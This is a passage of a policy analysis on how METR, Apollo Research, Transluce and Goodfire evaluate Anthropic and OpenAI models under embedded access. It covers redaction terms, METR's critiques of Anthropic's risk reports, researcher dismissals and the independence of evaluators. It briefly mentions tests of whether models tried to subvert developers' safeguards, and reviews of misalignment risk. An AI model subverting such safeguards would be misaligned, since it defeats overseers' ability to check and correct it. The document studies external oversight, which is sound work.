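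California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to summarise the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when they release a new model. A developer that involved no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, similarly centres on published safety protocols and incident reports.

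The arrangements that companies announced in autumn 2026 therefore depend mostly on contracts and public promises.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave what it calls employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

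OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication. The table compares three of the arrangements, using the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

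| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
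| Notable limit or protection | The company has no veto | Apollo can explain publicly how the limits affected its conclusions | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, welcomes the pilots but argues they fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access.

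The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in the table, because Transluce will have access to at least one such model and outsiders have no other source of information about them. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. As safeguards, Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, describe its working conditions using AEF-1, and give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee could act on a problem even if the public never hears about it.

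Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' safeguards and that models have not attempted this during internal use. The second is a good claim to test because one confirmed attempt would refute it. But an evaluator who only tests agreed claims may miss a risk that none of them covers. METR has more freedom in its first assessment at OpenAI, where it sets its own priorities within the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs.

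Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. It will analyze model internals mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the analysis to make improvements, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might want to buy it, whatever its intentions as an evaluator.

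Evaluators' funding arrangements also vary. Transluce accepts computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI for the pilot, but no money. METR does not charge Anthropic and accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR's money comes from individuals, charities and public bodies.

Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding preferable. An Accenture report that cleared Anthropic would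 need stronger published evidence than the same report from an evaluator Anthropic does not pay.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In 2026, it has repeatedly agreed that the risk is low but found Anthropic's case for that conclusion weak.

The first example is the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model could automate research and so contribute to a catastrophe. In its February report, Anthropic rated this risk very low, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It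 published both its original review and a second one reflecting Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers can see what changed.

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment (behaviour that departs from their developers' intentions) posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. The protection that comes from limited capabilities disappears as models improve. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

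METR's November findings, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), were less favorable to Anthropic. METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed, as before, that the catastrophic risk was low.

Access to the private version of the report revealed information that the public version left out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was defensible, but nobody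 outside the company could have discovered from the public report how close the estimate was to 2.

METR's own investigation of the speed-up was much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

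These reviews are some evidence that METR can reach conclusions a company would rather not hear. They are weaker evidence that it would detect a serious hidden danger, because so far it has agreed each time that the risk was low. If the risk was low, a careful evaluator and a lenient one would have reached the same verdict, so METR's criticisms of the evidence are a better indication of how careful it is than its verdicts are.

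### What a reader can infer from a redacted report

For the November investigation, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose how much they depended on redacted material.

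Such a statement is the first thing to look for in a redacted report. METR's statements from 2026 differ greatly.

| METR's report | What METR disclosed about redactions | What it means for readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot study of risks at four companies, February to March | With stated exceptions, nothing important to the conclusions was missing | They can judge most of the argument themselves |
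| Review of Anthropic's August report on automated research | It described every redaction that was important to the conclusions | They know where the gaps are |
| Investigation of research acceleration at Anthropic | Most of the most informative evidence was missing | They have to rely largely on METR's judgement |

The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models.

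In the third case, a reader can still check how much of the conclusion the published evidence supports. Scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

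These numbers roughly support the headline, so even without the hidden evidence, a reader would think that progress had probably sped up. They don't show the cause, which could be AI assistance, more computing power or more staff, so the 80% estimate needs other evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. A forecast of whether the acceleration will continue therefore depends heavily on material the public can't see.

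The published evidence may not be a fair sample of what the evaluator found. Suppose an evaluator finds ten relevant facts, six pointing to fast progress and four to slow progress, and the company redacts four of the six as commercially sensitive. The published report then contains two facts pointing to fast progress and four to slow progress, and a reader who weighs only those will reach the opposite conclusion from the evaluator. This can happen without the company intending it, because the most sensitive facts may all point the same way. When the evaluator's conclusion conflicts with the published evidence, whether to trust its judgement depends on its competence and interests.

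It isn't obvious what Anthropic would have wanted the report to conclude. Rapid AI-driven progress raises safety concerns, but it could also impress investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's broad agreement with the conclusions therefore doesn't count as an admission against its own interest.

Others would depend less on METR if a second reader had the unredacted report. The chair of a UK parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, saying that it could speed up other developers (White, 2026). White conceded in the letter that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

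Anthropic and METR have options between full publication and full secrecy. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read everything but publish only whether it agrees with METR. METR could also publish a commitment to the full text, using the hash method described earlier, and Anthropic could agree to release the text in two years, when much of the commercial information would probably be stale. Readers could then check whether the evidence had supported the conclusions. Expecting that check would also discourage both sides from slanting the conclusions now.

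### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Embedded evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR.

According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the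 dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the investigation's findings and the policies. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, especially if they aren't sure what they are allowed to say.

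OpenAI's terms for the embedded assessments bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is a reasonable way to keep rumours out of the findings, but it also means that a worried employee's account may never reach the public if OpenAI declines to confirm it and no document supports it. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined, which would deserve attention. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

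At Anthropic, management encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on risk. This helps, but a written rule would protect employees better. It could list the few subjects they may not discuss with an evaluator and promise that nobody will be punished for discussing anything else. California's law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but these recipients do not include private evaluators.

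### Security, cost and expertise

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit evaluators' access. Charnock and colleagues describe how an evaluator could leak trade secrets, use the probabilities a model returns to work out details of its design, or use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works with several companies could also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another.

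Other industries have dealt with similar problems. Evaluators can run their analyses through an interface that doesn't expose the model's weights, read sensitive documents in a supervised room and use temporary accounts that record what they open. Confidentiality agreements can cover what these measures don't. These safeguards protect files better than ideas, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could carry knowledge from one to the other. Assigning different people to each company would reduce that risk but require more staff. Some of the technical tools are also immature. Secure enclaves, which allow analysis of data that nobody can copy, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

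Security also doesn't justify every restriction. It is a good reason for a company to keep a model's weights on its own machines, but a poor reason to stop an evaluator from publishing a general conclusion about how an internal model behaves. Whether security justifies withholding a particular fact depends on what a rival or criminal could do with it.

Money seems to be a minor obstacle. METR's investigation took about 28 person-weeks, which would cost a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a leading model. The company's staff also have to spend time on an evaluation, though a single liaison and standard contract terms would save some of that time.

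Expertise is harder to find. The same few organisations keep appearing, and some of their people know each other well. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for financial auditors. That may be right, but an evaluator that excluded everyone with friends at an AI company might lose many of the people able to do the work. For now, a more practical rule is to publish the ties and keep staff away from reports on close friends or partners.

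In a small field, evaluators who trained together and use the same methods may also overlook the same problems, so agreement between METR and Apollo is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers of equal skill. Grading with similar AI judges would make shared oversights more likely. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. The amounts of money involved may be unimportant, but any blind spot in the model could affect both Anthropic's work and METR's check on it. Rerunning the main analyses with ordinary code or another developer's model would reduce this risk with little effort.

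Brundage and colleagues suggest combining specialists from several organisations, accrediting auditors and creating a body to inspect the auditors, as the United States does for accounting firms. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would let a newcomer check an established evaluator's work without having built up industry contacts over years.

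### Access that a company can withdraw

Gyges's strongest point is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners for writing a critical report, and those examiners can call on a regulator with legal powers.

When access is voluntary, a developer can withhold one model from outside evaluators and submit the next. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing by AISI, a British safety institute. AISI later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. A public record of which models outsiders had tested, with the reasons for any gaps, would make such refusals easier to notice.

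The reply to Gyges is that evaluators can provide useful information even without authority over a company. METR could not force Anthropic to change its August report, but it could tell the public that the report's threshold may already have been crossed, and journalists, investors and legislators could act on that. Apollo Research is more guarded in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), warning that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

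Goodwill is also least reliable when an evaluation matters most. A company loses little by admitting evaluators who will probably find a low risk. If it expected them to find a high risk shortly before a valuable release, it would have a strong reason to shorten their visit or narrow their questions. Companies' good behaviour in 2026 is only weak evidence of how they would act then. Brundage and colleagues propose making refusal costly, for example by requiring audits in government contracts and clarifying whether insurance policies cover harm from AI, which would give insurers a reason to demand their own audits. A legal right of access would go further, because evaluators could report bluntly without fear of being shut out.
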